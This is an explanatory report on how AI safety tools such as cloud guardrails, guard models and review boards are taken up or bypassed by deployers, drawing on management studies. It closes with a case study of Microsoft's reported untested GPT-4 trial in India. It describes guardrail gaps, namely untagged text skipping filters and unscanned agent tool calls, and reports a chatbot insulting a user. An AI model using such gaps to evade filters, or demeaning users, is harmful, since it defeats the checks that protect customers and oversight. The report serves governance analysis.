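# How AI safety tools built by a central developer are taken up by deployers in other organisations and regions

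## What is supplied, who receives it, and what decides whether it is used

AI safety tools are the classifiers, tests, review procedures and written rules that organisations use to keep AI systems from doing harm. Often one organisation builds a tool and another uses it. An AI company writes a filter and other firms run it; a government institute publishes a set of test questions and hopes that agencies abroad will apply it; the head office of a multinational adopts a charter for its subsidiaries. Whether the tool makes anyone safer depends on what the recipients can do with it, whether they trust it, and what they stand to gain or lose by using it. Scholars of multinational companies have measured similar influences on how ordinary management practices spread.

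This report uses plainer names for the parties than legislators do. A central developer is the organisation or head office that builds a safety tool for others to use. A deployer puts an AI system in front of users and decides which safety tools run with it. A regional team is a deployer, subsidiary or public agency that serves one country, language or market. Localisation means changing a tool to suit the language, law and customs of one place.

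### Four parties to one chatbot

Suppose a bank runs a chatbot for its customers, using a language model trained by another company. A cloud company resells access to that model and supplies its own filters. The bank's head office in Madrid signs the contract and sets rules for every branch, and a team in Budapest builds the chatbot and runs it in Hungarian. Microsoft offers these kinds of controls through its Foundry service, and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, offers them through Bedrock.

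The model developer supplies the first safeguards by training the model to refuse certain requests and forbidding certain uses in its terms. AWS, writing for public-sector customers, notes that trained refusals vary between model families and even between versions within one family, so a deployer that upgrades its model may unintentionally change its safeguards. The developer can also monitor use after the sale. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes how the company's safety systems still flag content for its own review when customers run Claude models on Microsoft's infrastructure.

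The cloud company adds its own safety controls. Microsoft gives the models it sells a default guardrail, which is a set of controls that check the user's message and the model's answer for particular risks. The bank may choose the severity at which the filters for hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence react, but it needs Microsoft's approval to switch a filter off. In December 2025, Microsoft let only "managed customers" apply for full control and was accepting no new customers into that group. Microsoft does not offer content filtering for certain types of model that it rents out by the call. AWS checks for abuse itself, and keeps the traffic of certain models for up to 30 days to do so. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* includes an exemption for eligible customers, which ends on 31 December 2026.

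Madrid's strongest control dates from 3 April 2026. A central security team can name one guardrail in a policy, and Bedrock then applies it to every model call from any account in the organisation (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards*, 2026). The branches cannot modify it. Budapest can add a guardrail for its own account and another for the chatbot. All three then run together and the strictest setting prevails, so Budapest can only tighten the rules (AWS, *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements*, 2026).

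The team's software can tag only parts of a message for checking, and the rest then skips the filter. To prevent this, the head office must set one field in its policy to "ignore". AWS recommends this in its draft documentation of January 2026, but the sample policy beneath that advice sets the field to "honor". An administrator who copied the sample would therefore still let untagged text skip the filter.

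Microsoft settles conflicts between layers the other way. If Budapest turns its chatbot into an agent (a model that can operate other software), the agent inherits the model's guardrail until someone assigns it a different one, which then replaces the model's entirely. In Microsoft's example, the new guardrail checks for violence in the user's message and the final answer but not in tool calls, so whatever passes between the agent and its software is not scanned. A head office that lets Budapest assign guardrails on such a platform in effect lets Budapest decide which checks apply to its agent.

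The deployer in Budapest is last in the chain and has many options. It can write standing instructions for the model, retrain it on the bank's own letters, add a filter, or use a different seller's model. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, use the term "downstream developer" for anyone who modifies another organisation's model. They warn that such a developer can raise the risk unintentionally and may know too little about the underlying model to notice, while the original developer cannot foresee every modification. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, extend the point to the whole chain, where each party usually sees and controls only the part it manages, so it may be unclear what each contributed to a harmful answer.

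### What each kind of tool asks of its recipient

A guard model is a separate classifier that checks an AI system's inputs or outputs and flags harmful text. Its harm taxonomy, the list of categories and definitions its maker chose, determines what counts as harmful. A test suite is a fixed set of prompts and scoring rules used to measure how safely a system behaves. In a review procedure, people examine a planned system before launch and approve it, send it back or stop it. A charter sets out principles, and documentation explains how a system works and where it fails. In both cases, it is up to the recipient to act on them.

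| Safety tool | Data | Staff | Computing | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model | Labelled local messages, to check its accuracy | Someone who can set thresholds and study errors | An extra model run on every message | The right to block an answer |
| Test suite | Prompts and expected answers in the local language | Translators and graders | A batch of runs before each release | The right to delay a release |
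| Review procedure | A full account of the planned system | Senior people from several departments | Almost none | A veto |
| Charter or documentation | Knowledge of local products and law | Someone to turn principles into settings | None | Managers who will enforce it |

A charter takes almost no effort to send but leaves nearly all the work to the recipient. For example, someone in Budapest has to decide what "treat customers fairly" means for a chatbot that discusses overdrafts. If a review board has no veto, the product team is free to ignore its advice.

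The guard model arrives ready to run, but its makers do not promise that it works everywhere. In *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, AWS urges customers to test their own languages and warns that guardrails "are ineffective with languages that aren't supported". Support varies by tier and filter, which matters for the bank. AWS sells its content filter in two tiers. The older one, Classic, covers English, French and Spanish. The newer one, Standard, covers dozens of languages, but AWS tuned it for only some of them, including Spanish, and tested it in Hungarian without tuning it. The filter for sensitive personal information, which a bank presumably wants more than most, covers 17 languages but not Hungarian.

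A deployer in Madrid could therefore choose the Classic tier, test it in Spanish and find nothing wrong. According to AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies*, the Standard tier uses cross-Region inference, which means AWS may process a request in another of its geographical regions. A bank with strict rules about where customer data may travel would have to check whether it can use Standard, even though it is the better filter.

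### Measuring a classifier in two languages

Two numbers describe how well a guard model does its job. Precision is the share of its alarms that are right. Recall is the share of the harmful messages that it catches. The F1 score combines them on a scale from 0 to 100:

F1 = 100 × (2 × precision × recall) / (precision + recall)

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either one is low. If 20 in 100 messages are harmful, a classifier that flags every message has perfect recall but only 20% precision, and its F1 score is 33 out of 100.

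In a hypothetical test, the bank runs one guard model on 100 Spanish messages and 100 Hungarian ones, with 20 harmful messages in each set.

| | Spanish | Hungarian |
|---|---|---|
| Messages flagged | 20 | 10 |
| Harmful messages caught | 18 | 6 |
| False alarms | 2 | 4 |
| Harmful messages missed | 2 | 14 |
| Precision | 18/20 = 90% | 6/10 = 60% |
| Recall | 18/20 = 90% | 6/20 = 30% |
| F1 score | 90 | 40 |

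The software is the same in both columns. The classifier learned from examples, and if few of them were in Hungarian, it had little chance to learn that language's slang, insults and indirect threats. A combined score can hide the gap. If Madrid tests 900 Spanish messages and 100 Hungarian ones, at the same rates as in the table, the combined F1 score is 86, and Madrid would see the Hungarian score of 40 only by scoring those messages separately.

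Even the Spanish score of 90 will fall in real use, because most customers write nothing harmful. The classifier wrongly flagged 2 of 80 harmless messages, or 2.5%. Among 10,000 real messages of which 100 are harmful, it would catch 90 and wrongly flag about 248 harmless ones, for a precision of 27% and an F1 score of 41. F1 scores from test sets with different shares of harmful text are not directly comparable, and this caution applies to most published figures on guard models.

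The deployer can adjust the balance between missed harm and false alarms. A classifier usually gives each message a score and raises an alarm above some threshold. On IBM's platform the threshold runs from 0 to 1, and a lower value catches more harm but also flags more innocent text. According to IBM's *Filtering foundation model content with AI guardrails*, a value of 1 disables the filter. The F1 score treats the two kinds of error alike, which a bank may not want to do. False alarms can themselves do harm. Neumann and Singh sketch a workplace chatbot in which an employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed", a classifier flags this as a mental health crisis, and the employer ends up with a formal report on file.

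Suppliers seldom publish everything a regional team needs. AWS advertises that its guardrails block "up to 88%" of harmful text and images, which is an upper limit on recall. Its announcement does not give precision (the share of blocked content that is actually harmful) or break the results down by language, so a team in Budapest would learn little from the figure and would have to run its own test.

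### Five outcomes

The Budapest team may use the guardrail and the head office's settings as supplied, adapt them, or replace the guardrail with a different guard model. Adapting them could mean changing the classifier's threshold, rewriting the harm taxonomy, or, where the licence and software allow, retraining the classifier on Hungarian messages.

The team may also use the tool in form only. Organisation theorists call this ceremonial adoption, meaning that people carry out a required practice without believing in its value. The guardrail is on and the console in Madrid lists it as enforced, but nobody in Budapest reads the alarms or expects them to mean much. From a distance, this is hard to distinguish from real use. The checks that AWS recommends after installation confirm that the guardrail runs on every call, but they do not measure how much abuse in Hungarian it lets through.

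Finally, the team or the whole bank may refuse the tool openly or bypass it quietly, for instance by leaving text untagged or by sending customers' questions to a model outside the official contract. One possible case of open refusal, which is second-hand and unverified, comes from the Netherlands. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that Claude models on Foundry had no European data zone, which would keep data processing within Europe, and quoted an anonymous Reddit user whose client, "a big Dutch bank", barred the models for that reason. The worry about where data goes does involve a safety tool. InfoQ concluded from Microsoft's documentation that content flagged for Anthropic's review can leave Microsoft's cloud, whereas Anthropic states that it stores such content in that cloud for models hosted there. These accounts do not quite match, and a cautious bank might well refuse for that reason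 alone.

The five outcomes are not ranked from good to bad. Replacing a guardrail that scores 40 in Hungarian with one that scores 80 protects the bank's customers better than using the original faithfully. Refusing a tool may be sensible where using it would break a local rule.

### Ability, trust and incentives

The standard account of an organisation's ability to use other people's inventions is *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990). The paper defines absorptive capacity as the ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. It argues that this ability depends largely on prior related knowledge, from basic skills and a shared vocabulary to familiarity with recent work in the field. One experiment it cites compared students learning LISP as their first programming language with students who already knew Pascal. The Pascal students learned LISP much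 more effectively, in part because they better understood the concepts behind it. Likewise, an engineer in Budapest who has tuned a spam filter already knows what a threshold does and will think to ask for a safety tool's recall in Hungarian.

One such engineer may not be enough. Cohen and Levinthal use the word "gatekeeper" for a person who follows outside developments and translates them for colleagues, but the colleagues also need some background to understand the translation. An organisation cannot simply buy this ability, because much of the necessary knowledge concerns its own routines and needs, which newcomers learn only by working there. For example, a consultant may understand guard models very well but not know how Hungarians complain about a mortgage.

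Absorptive capacity also builds on itself. A firm that neglects a fast-moving field fails to notice when the field becomes important, and finds it harder to catch up later. Cohen and Levinthal call the extreme case "lockout". They suspect that it explains some of what managers dismiss as the "not-invented-here" syndrome, the habit of rejecting outside ideas, because an idea may be too far from what the firm knows for anyone there to appreciate it. They also point out that a firm already needs some absorptive capacity to see the value of having more. For example, a team that cannot measure a safety filter's recall may see few alerts and conclude that its system is safe, even if the filter catches only 30% of what it should flag.

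Cohen and Levinthal were writing about research and innovation in firms, and their definition of absorptive capacity ends with "to commercial ends". But the people a safety tool protects are often not the ones who pay for it. A bank may be able to use a guard model and still not do so, so ability cannot fully explain whether a tool is used.

Whether a tool is used also depends partly on trust in at least three things. The first is the tool's accuracy, which can change after purchase. In *Content Filter Severity Downgrade* (2026), a post on Microsoft's support forum, a customer complained that messages the filter used to block as highly severe were now passing with a low rating, though the customer had changed nothing. This is a single unverified report, and the filter may have improved, since the first example is a harmless Korean question about the latest IT news. Even so, a deployer that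 cannot tell whether a change is an improvement or a failure has reason to be uneasy.

A recipient must also trust the supplier's motives. If a cloud company stores a bank's traffic to look for abuse, the bank has to trust the company not to use it for anything else. AWS states that it does not share the stored text with outside model developers. Recipients also need continued supply, because a team that builds its safety checks around one company's product is stuck if the product disappears. When Claude models on Foundry moved from public preview to general availability in June 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were not included. Virtualization Review (2026) saw the episode as a sign of how fragile access to a model can be "when safety, capacity and government oversight collide".

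Head offices also have to decide how far to trust their branches. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* recommends checking everything if the head office would rather not rely on teams to tag sensitive text correctly, and checking only tagged text if it trusts them.

Incentives depend on who pays, who takes the blame and who gains from speed. AWS charges for each guardrail that a head office enforces, so every added layer costs more. The checks also count against the usage limits of the account that makes the call, so a decision in Madrid can use up Budapest's allowance, whichever office pays the bill. Blame is harder to trace, for the reason Neumann and Singh give, and a party that expects others to be blamed has less reason to pay for Hungarian test messages. Speed matters most to the people with a launch date. If the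 manager in Budapest earns a bonus for opening the chatbot in March, a guardrail that Madrid has already approved is attractive because nobody has to test it again.

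## A quality practice sent to a multinational's foreign subsidiaries

Multinational companies required their foreign subsidiaries to adopt certain practices long before anyone deployed AI. One of these was quality management, a set of methods for finding the causes of defects and changing the work to keep them from recurring. A head office can order every factory to hold weekly quality meetings and chart its errors. An inspector can confirm that the meetings take place, but can less easily find out whether anyone at the factory thinks they are worth the time.

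Kostova and Roth (2002), in *Adoption of an organizational practice by subsidiaries of multinational corporations*, studied how the subsidiaries of one multinational took up a quality practice. They gathered data from 534 managers and 3,238 other employees at 104 locations in ten countries, or about five managers and 31 other employees per location. Hearing from so many people below the managers helps because a manager who dislikes a new programme may tell head office that it is running when it is not, or may adopt only the parts that the staff will accept.

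### Between the host country and the parent

A foreign subsidiary has to satisfy its parent company while dealing with the laws, customers and habits of its host country. Kostova and Roth call this institutional duality. In their model, the host country's institutional profile and the subsidiary's relationship with its parent each influence adoption.

Kostova developed and validated an instrument for measuring countries' institutional profiles, and published scores for ten countries. The instrument has three dimensions: regulatory (laws and rules), cognitive (what people in the country generally know and understand) and normative (what they value). A country might, for example, have laws that reward certified factories but few workers who have ever seen an error chart. The scores apply only to quality management, so a company could not reuse them for a different practice. A country where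 people know and admire quality methods may have no comparable tradition of protecting customers' data, for instance.

The relationship with the parent consists of how far the subsidiary depends on the parent, trusts it and identifies with it. Each gives people a different reason to follow an order. A factory that depends on its parent for money and parts has a strong reason to obey, but dependence is likely to produce obedience more easily than a belief that the order is sensible. If the factory's managers trust the parent, they are more likely to assume that competent people chose the practice in good faith. If they identify with the parent, they may come to see the practice as their own.

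Kostova and Roth found general support for their model. This is a reason to look at both the country and the relationship, though it does not settle which matters more. The evidence on countries is thinner than the number of employees suggests, because the 104 locations were in only ten countries, which presumably differed in wealth, schooling and much else besides their attitude to quality management. A study of one multinational also cannot show what happens under a parent with a different reputation. Finally, trust can be an effect of a successful quality programme as well as a cause, because a factory where the programme has gone well has good grounds to trust the people who sent it.

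### When people carry out a practice they do not value

Kostova and Roth also set out conditions that lead to ceremonial adoption, or adoption in form only. To recognise it, a researcher has to measure what people do separately from what they think of it. Gondo and Amis (2013), in *Variations in Practice Adoption*, make the same separation in theoretical terms and call the two dimensions implementation and acceptance. Together they allow four combinations:

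| | People value the practice | People do not value it |
|---|---|---|
| **People carry it out** | Full adoption | Ceremonial adoption |
| **People do not carry it out** | Willing but not doing it | Rejection |

An inspector who checks only whether the meetings take place can tell which row a factory belongs in, but not which column. The inspector will therefore miss ceremonial adoption, and will also be unable to distinguish a factory that would gladly hold the meetings but has nobody trained to run them from one that refuses. The willing factory needs a trainer, while the other needs a better argument or possibly a different practice.

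Ceremonial adoption need not be deliberate deception. Gondo and Amis argue that scholars have relied too much on the idea that people consciously decide how to adopt a practice, and have neglected how much people think about the practice at all. Employees may attend a quality meeting every Monday without ever having decided that it is useless. If so, head office will not find anyone who set out to deceive it, and asking employees to explain their resistance may only prompt them to make up a reason.

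Ceremonial adoption can also be useful to subsidiaries. Earlier research held that it protects them, which makes sense if the parent and the host country make incompatible demands, because the subsidiary can satisfy the parent on paper while working in a way that suits local conditions. Fushimi (2024), in *Ceremonial implementation at overseas locations*, applied this idea to the public sector by examining how such protection arises, lasts and breaks down in the overseas offices of a government development agency. The head office still has a problem, because it believes it has a working practice when it does not. But stricter inspection may be the wrong remedy if the practice conflicts with what local people need.

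### How practices move inside a firm

Distance and national culture cannot be the whole explanation, because practices also fail to spread between similar units of the same company. Szulanski (1996), in *Exploring Internal Stickiness*, reports finding otherwise comparable units whose performance differed by a factor of up to ten, and quite often by a factor of two. General Motors had great difficulty moving manufacturing practices between its divisions, and IBM had only limited success with logistics and hardware design. Szulanski calls the difficulty of moving knowledge within a firm "internal stickiness", and he set out to measure its sources.

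He divides a transfer into four stages. Initiation covers everything that leads to the decision to transfer the practice. Somebody notices that one unit gets better results, works out how, and judges whether another unit could do the same. Gathering and weighing that information often takes months. During implementation, resources pass between the source (the unit that already has the practice) and the recipient, and the practice is often adapted to the recipient's expected needs. Ramp-up starts on the first day of use. The recipient is likely to use the practice badly at first, and has a fairly short time to fix unexpected problems. Integration begins once results are satisfactory and continues as the practice becomes routine.

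Szulanski used a questionnaire to ask about the problems specific to each stage. For initiation, respondents were asked whether people in the company agreed on which unit had the best results, and for implementation, whether the recipient could spare people to be trained. Questions about ramp-up included whether newly trained employees had left, forcing the recipient to hire replacements in a hurry. For integration, respondents reported whether temporary workarounds had become habits.

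Szulanski preferred such questions to a simple count of costs. Working out how much difficulty added to a transfer's cost requires knowing what the transfer would have cost without it, and companies seldom know this. Two problems can also cost the same but differ greatly, for example when one is routine and the other needs senior managers to step in. He therefore asked how eventful each transfer had been, reasoning that an easy transfer gives people little to remark on. He also measured each transfer's outcome by asking about delays, overspending and the recipient's satisfaction.

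More than 60 companies showed interest in the study, 12 got through the first phase and Szulanski accepted eight, among them Chevron, Kaiser Permanente and Rank Xerox. The eight companies supplied 122 transfers of 38 practices, which ranged from software development procedures to activity-based costing, an accounting method. For each transfer, he sent questionnaires to the source, the recipient and a third party. He received 271 back, a response rate of 61%. Surveying several sides is one of the study's strengths, since a source and a recipient may well disagree about whose fault a delay was.

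### What went with a difficult transfer

The questionnaire also measured nine possible barriers. To relate them to the five measures of difficulty (one for each stage and one for the outcome), Szulanski used canonical correlation, a method for comparing two groups of variables. It forms a weighted sum of each group:

D = a₁y₁ + a₂y₂ + … + a₅y₅

B = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₉x₉

Here the y's are the measures of difficulty and the x's are the barriers, all put on a common scale. The method chooses the weights a and b that maximise the correlation between D and B. A barrier with a large weight contributes a lot to the combined score that correlates best with difficulty.

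| Barrier | Weight |
|---|---|
| The recipient lacks absorptive capacity (the ability to use outside knowledge) | 0.53 |
| Causal ambiguity: people cannot say exactly why the practice works | 0.34 |
| An arduous relationship: contact between the units is laborious and distant | 0.33 |
| The recipient lacks motivation | 0.18 |
| The organisation around the two units hinders transfers | 0.10 |
| The practice is unproven | 0.09 |
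| The recipient does not see the source as reliable | 0.09 |
| The source lacks motivation | 0.05 |
| The recipient lacks retentive capacity (the ability to make a new practice routine) | −0.25 |

The correlation between the two sums was 0.87, which is very high, but the method is designed to find the highest possible correlation. By a more cautious measure, the nine barriers together accounted for about 55% of the variation in the five measures of difficulty.

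The two motivation weights add up to only 0.23, less than any one of the three largest, although managers usually blame poor motivation when a practice fails to spread. Szulanski lists jealousy between divisions, turf protection, resistance to change and the "not-invented-here" syndrome among their favourite explanations. He concluded that companies that rely on incentives alone are addressing the wrong problem, and might do better to build up their units' ability to learn, bring units closer together and work out why their practices succeed.

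The negative weight at the bottom of the table surprised Szulanski. Taken at face value, it means recipients that were less able to keep up a new routine had easier transfers. He suggests this is because companies reported each transfer only four to eight months after the recipient began using the practice. At that point, a unit that is good at keeping routines may still be holding on to its old ones, which it has to unlearn first. This is plausible, but he offered it after seeing the result and did not test it.

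Among the measures of difficulty, integration had the largest weight, at 0.44, and ramp-up the smallest, at 0.07. The questions about integration included whether it was clear why the recipient needed the practice, whether the justification for it made sense, and whether people's own values favoured it. A unit that had adopted a practice ceremonially, in Kostova and Roth's sense, should therefore have scored badly on integration, even if the transfer finished on time and within budget. Szulanski treats doubts about a practice as part of a difficult transfer, whereas a manager might see them as its cause.

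### How far the ranking can be trusted

Szulanski chose companies that had strong incentives to transfer practices, were trying to do so and considered it a priority. That made sense for finding transfers to study, but it probably left him with few companies that did not care. If motivation varied little across his sample, it could not explain much of the variation in how well transfers went, even if motivation does affect transfer.

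Szulanski acknowledges that failed transfers were also hard to find. If a unit refused a practice at the outset, there was no transfer to study, and these are the cases where one would most expect motivation to matter. The study supports the claim that ability and relationships mattered more than motivation in transfers that went ahead at companies that wanted them. It is much weaker evidence that motivation is unimportant when a supplier offers a practice to an organisation that can refuse it.

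Some of the questions about barriers also resemble those about difficulty. To measure absorptive capacity, Szulanski asked whether the recipient had the skills and technical competence to take on the practice. To measure difficulty during implementation, he asked whether the recipient knew what to ask the source and could recognise its own requirements. A recipient that knows what to ask is already showing absorptive capacity. He also measured difficulty by asking whether the source could easily explain how it got its results, which is close to asking about causal ambiguity. Some of the correlation is therefore built into the questionnaire. It is impossible to tell how much from the published results, but the overlap favours two of the three barriers that ranked highest.

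The sample was also small. Because many people skipped the questions about outcomes, the main analysis estimated 14 weights from only 87 of the 271 questionnaires. Szulanski repeated the analysis without the outcome measure, which raised the number of questionnaires to 142. The same three barriers came first in the same order, but some of the others changed places, and he warned that the sample may be too small for weights other than the three largest to be stable. The method does not test whether each weight differs from zero. Several questionnaires could describe the same transfer, so they were not fully independent.

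Like Kostova and Roth, Szulanski relied largely on what people reported about their own organisations. A recipient that has just been through a painful transfer may remember the source as distant and unhelpful, even if the two got on well enough at first. His study design cannot distinguish this from his preferred explanation, that a poor relationship makes the transfer painful.

### Trust and the relationship

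Trust is one of the main features of the relationship with the parent in Kostova and Roth's model. In Szulanski's results, the barrier that sounds most like distrust, a source that does not seem reliable, has a weight of only 0.09, so the two studies might seem to disagree about trust.

But his scale for reliability covered more than trust. It included whether the source had a hidden agenda, and also whether it had invented the practice, had enough resources to support the transfer and had succeeded with transfers before. The scale's internal consistency, or how closely answers to its items agreed, was 0.64. This was the lowest of all the scales he used and below the 0.7 that researchers usually want. Imprecise measurement tends to make a real influence look weaker.

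The arduous relationship, which had a weight of 0.33, concerned how easily the two units communicated and how close they were. Szulanski classes it as a knowledge barrier because the recipient gets knowledge through the relationship when it needs it. One could equally class it as social, because people ask more questions and admit more readily that they are lost when they are talking to someone they know and trust. His main conclusion, that knowledge barriers outweigh motivational ones, depends partly on this choice. If the relationship is reclassified, absorptive capacity and causal ambiguity still have large weights, but the contrast between knowledge and motivation is less clear.

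A head office acting on these results would therefore be unwise to treat trust as only a matter of reputation. A subsidiary may be sure of its parent's honesty and competence and still not know whom to call when it can no longer understand the error charts.

### The supplier's own ability

Absorptive capacity concerns the recipient of knowledge. Management scholars use the term desorptive capacity for the sender's ability to see where else its knowledge could be used and to pass it on in a form that others can apply. An organisation can be good at something and still lack this ability. For example, a factory may have very few defects because a foreman can hear when a machine is about to fail, but the foreman has never had to explain how.

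Szulanski measured two barriers on the source's side, its motivation and its perceived reliability, but did not measure this ability separately. Many of his questions still touch on it, including whether the source understood the recipient's situation, whether usable manuals existed, whether those manuals described what people really did at work, and whether the source ended up doing much of what the recipient should have done. The low weights for the source's side are therefore weak evidence of how much a skilled supplier can achieve. A supplier can also partly reduce causal ambiguity, which had the second-largest weight, by finding out why its practice works before sending it to anyone else.

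A supplier also has to decide how much the recipient may change the practice. In a questionnaire, Szulanski counted some changes as signs of trouble, such as those that were unnecessary or went against an expert's advice, and asked whether the recipient's changes had created new problems. This approach fits a practice whose many parts work together, because a recipient that drops the part it finds tedious may lose the benefit of the rest.

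Other researchers see more value in adaptation. According to *Micro processes of translation in the transfer of practices*, scholars increasingly hold that a subsidiary has to modify a head office's practice for its staff to believe in it rather than accept it superficially. The two positions are partly compatible, since a subsidiary can make both good and bad changes. But it has to understand the practice to tell which are which, and a subsidiary new to quality management may not.

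A supplier can get around this by deciding in advance which parts are safe to change. *How are practices made to vary?* (Ansari, Reinecke and Spaan, 2014) examines an aerospace multinational whose quality practice had some mandatory parts and others that its sites could adapt. A head office might, for instance, require every site to record defects in the same way but let each choose how to run its meetings. This is harder for the supplier than sending out a finished manual, because it must know which parts produce the results.

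These lessons apply best to practices that many people perform together. Szulanski told companies to leave out anything a single person could do, so his results do not show how hard it is to install software. They are more relevant to a head office such as that of LVMH, the luxury goods group, which has an AI charter for more than fifty business units. Software can still involve shared work after installation, and the same barriers may appear then, when people have to interpret its output and keep using it. In Szulanski's data, too, the difficulty most closely associated with the barriers came during integration, after the recipient had achieved satisfactory results.

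## The Microsoft and OpenAI safety board and the Bing test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI have worked together on AI since 2019. OpenAI develops its models on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft builds them into products such as its search engine, Bing. In 2021 they set up a procedure for reviewing new models before release, which they run through a joint Deployment Safety Board. According to several later news reports, Microsoft let people in India use an early version of the then-unreleased GPT-4 in 2022 without the board's approval.

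Microsoft helped to design the safety board's review process, whereas the factories in Kostova and Roth's study received their quality practice from a parent company. Microsoft also employed many people who understood AI models, so a lack of absorptive capacity can hardly explain a skipped review. The case is therefore more informative about trust and incentives, although much of the evidence comes from former OpenAI insiders, some of them on bad terms with its chief executive, Sam Altman.

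### What the joint board was for

Microsoft (2023) described the board in a statement prepared for the UK government's AI Safety Summit. Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger a review when a model reaches them. The review is supposed to happen before the model's first release or its "downstream deployment", meaning its use in a further product. The review is partly meant to discover what the model can do.

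Staff prepare detailed documents for the board, using Microsoft's internal standard for responsible AI and OpenAI's experience of building and releasing models. The documents record how the companies have identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. Where appropriate, they cover adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave, and evaluations by outsiders. Microsoft then does its own review of the finished product, where it can add safeguards and measure whether they work.

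Microsoft did not name the board's members when it described the board. It named Brad Smith and Kevin Scott as the two chairs of its Responsible AI Council, but that is a separate body inside Microsoft. More importantly, Microsoft did not explain whether the joint board could stop a release, what would happen if the two companies disagreed, or what either could do if the other went ahead anyway.

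The trigger is also open to interpretation. A company that shows a new model to some of its users in one country may regard this as a test and not a release, even though members of the public are using the model. Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold also requires judgement, and the people best placed to decide work for companies that want to launch it. Microsoft published its description on 26 October 2023, about a year after the Indian test, so the rules in 2022 may have been different.

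Microsoft listed GPT-4 among the models the board had reviewed but gave no date for the review, so the listing does not show whether the Indian test had approval. The board could have reviewed GPT-4 after people in India had used an early version but before the official release.

### What users in India saw

Microsoft was testing chatbots in India well before GPT-4 existed. A spokesperson told Semafor in February 2023 that the company began testing a chat feature there in late 2020, using "earlier models". Microsoft code-named the chatbot Sydney.

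According to a post on a Microsoft forum, the chatbot told a user during testing in 2022 that she was "irrelevant and doomed" and was wasting her time and energy. Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. A customer service representative replied that she was not sure she understood the post and asked whether it concerned Bing.

The GPT-4 test happened in the same year. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) describes it as a quiet test through Bing whose users did not know which model they were using. If so, the woman the chatbot insulted could not have told Microsoft whether GPT-4 was responsible. Her complaint is good evidence that a Microsoft chatbot behaved badly in India before the public launch, but much weaker evidence about GPT-4, which reportedly lacked approval, because Microsoft had used other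 models in its Indian tests.

Microsoft launched the new Bing to the public in February 2023. OpenAI had urged Microsoft to go slowly, according to a Wall Street Journal report published that June. The Tribune's summary of the report, *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*, says OpenAI cautioned that reducing the chatbot's inaccurate and strange answers might take time. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* adds that the Journal described tensions between the two companies. These warnings were about the public launch, but Madhyamam reports that OpenAI had also advised against the Indian test, which would mean that Microsoft overrode its partner twice.

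The chatbot was soon belligerent towards American users too, and Kevin Roose of The New York Times wrote about his disturbing conversations with it. Mikhail Parakhin, Microsoft's chief executive for advertising and web services, responded on Twitter that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later conceded that the analysis behind this claim seemed to have missed a few such complaints.

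Microsoft's spokesperson told Semafor that lessons from India had helped shape the new Bing. If the executive in charge had heard of no complaints, it seems unlikely that the company learned much there about how the chatbot treated users. Perhaps the lessons concerned other things, such as what people liked to ask. Semafor also noted that Microsoft had not at first disclosed the test in India.

Eight months after the launch, in its statement for the UK summit, Microsoft presented Bing as an example of careful work. It described attacks by its own testers before the preview, filters on the chatbot's answers, a limit on the length of conversations and a gradual release that would let it fix problems before they reached more people. Microsoft did not mention India in that example, although a trial in one country is presumably the sort of gradual release it had in mind.

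### How the missing approval came to light

In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, raised the matter in The New York Times. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports his claim that there were employees who thought Microsoft had put a new and inadequately tested version of GPT-4 into Bing. The company denied this. According to Madhyamam, its spokesman Frank Shaw told the Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4.

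The Wall Street Journal covered the story again in 2025, in an excerpt from a book about OpenAI by its reporter Keach Hagey. Two summaries of the Journal's account, Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* and *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, both report that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. Windows Central adds that an OpenAI director heard about the test from an employee after a directors' meeting that Altman had attended without mentioning the test.

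In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who drew on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. The blogger thezvi quotes their passage on India in *OpenAI #16*. Farrow and Marantz identify the director as Tasha McCauley. An employee took her aside as she left a meeting and asked if she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI at the time, told the magazine that the episode was "kind of completely ignored".

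Microsoft has since changed its account. Madhyamam reports that the company confirmed, after the New Yorker article appeared, that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. Madhyamam is the only source for that timing, and the confirmation may have come earlier. As Madhyamam reports it, Microsoft confirmed only which model it used, not that the test lacked the board's approval.

The two sides now appear to agree that an early GPT-4 ran in Bing in India in 2022. It is less certain that the test lacked the safety board's approval, but this is well reported. Hagey, Farrow and Marantz are experienced journalists, and their accounts match on the main point. However, they were covering the same small group of people and probably shared some sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent accounts would be.

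The accounts also differ on important details. In the passage that thezvi quotes, Microsoft acted "without completing a required safety review", while the summaries of Hagey's book refer to a lack of approval. If a review was under way and Microsoft did not wait for it, the company knew it was skipping a required step. If nobody had asked for a review, the people running the test may have thought that a trial in one country did not need one. The New Yorker passage also describes the model as an early version of ChatGPT, not of GPT-4.

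It is also unclear who at OpenAI knew about the test. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI advised Microsoft against it, but also that OpenAI's leaders were unaware of it at the time. These could both be true if the advice came from more junior staff. But the complaint against Altman is that he kept the test from the directors, which he could only have done if he knew about it by the time of the meeting.

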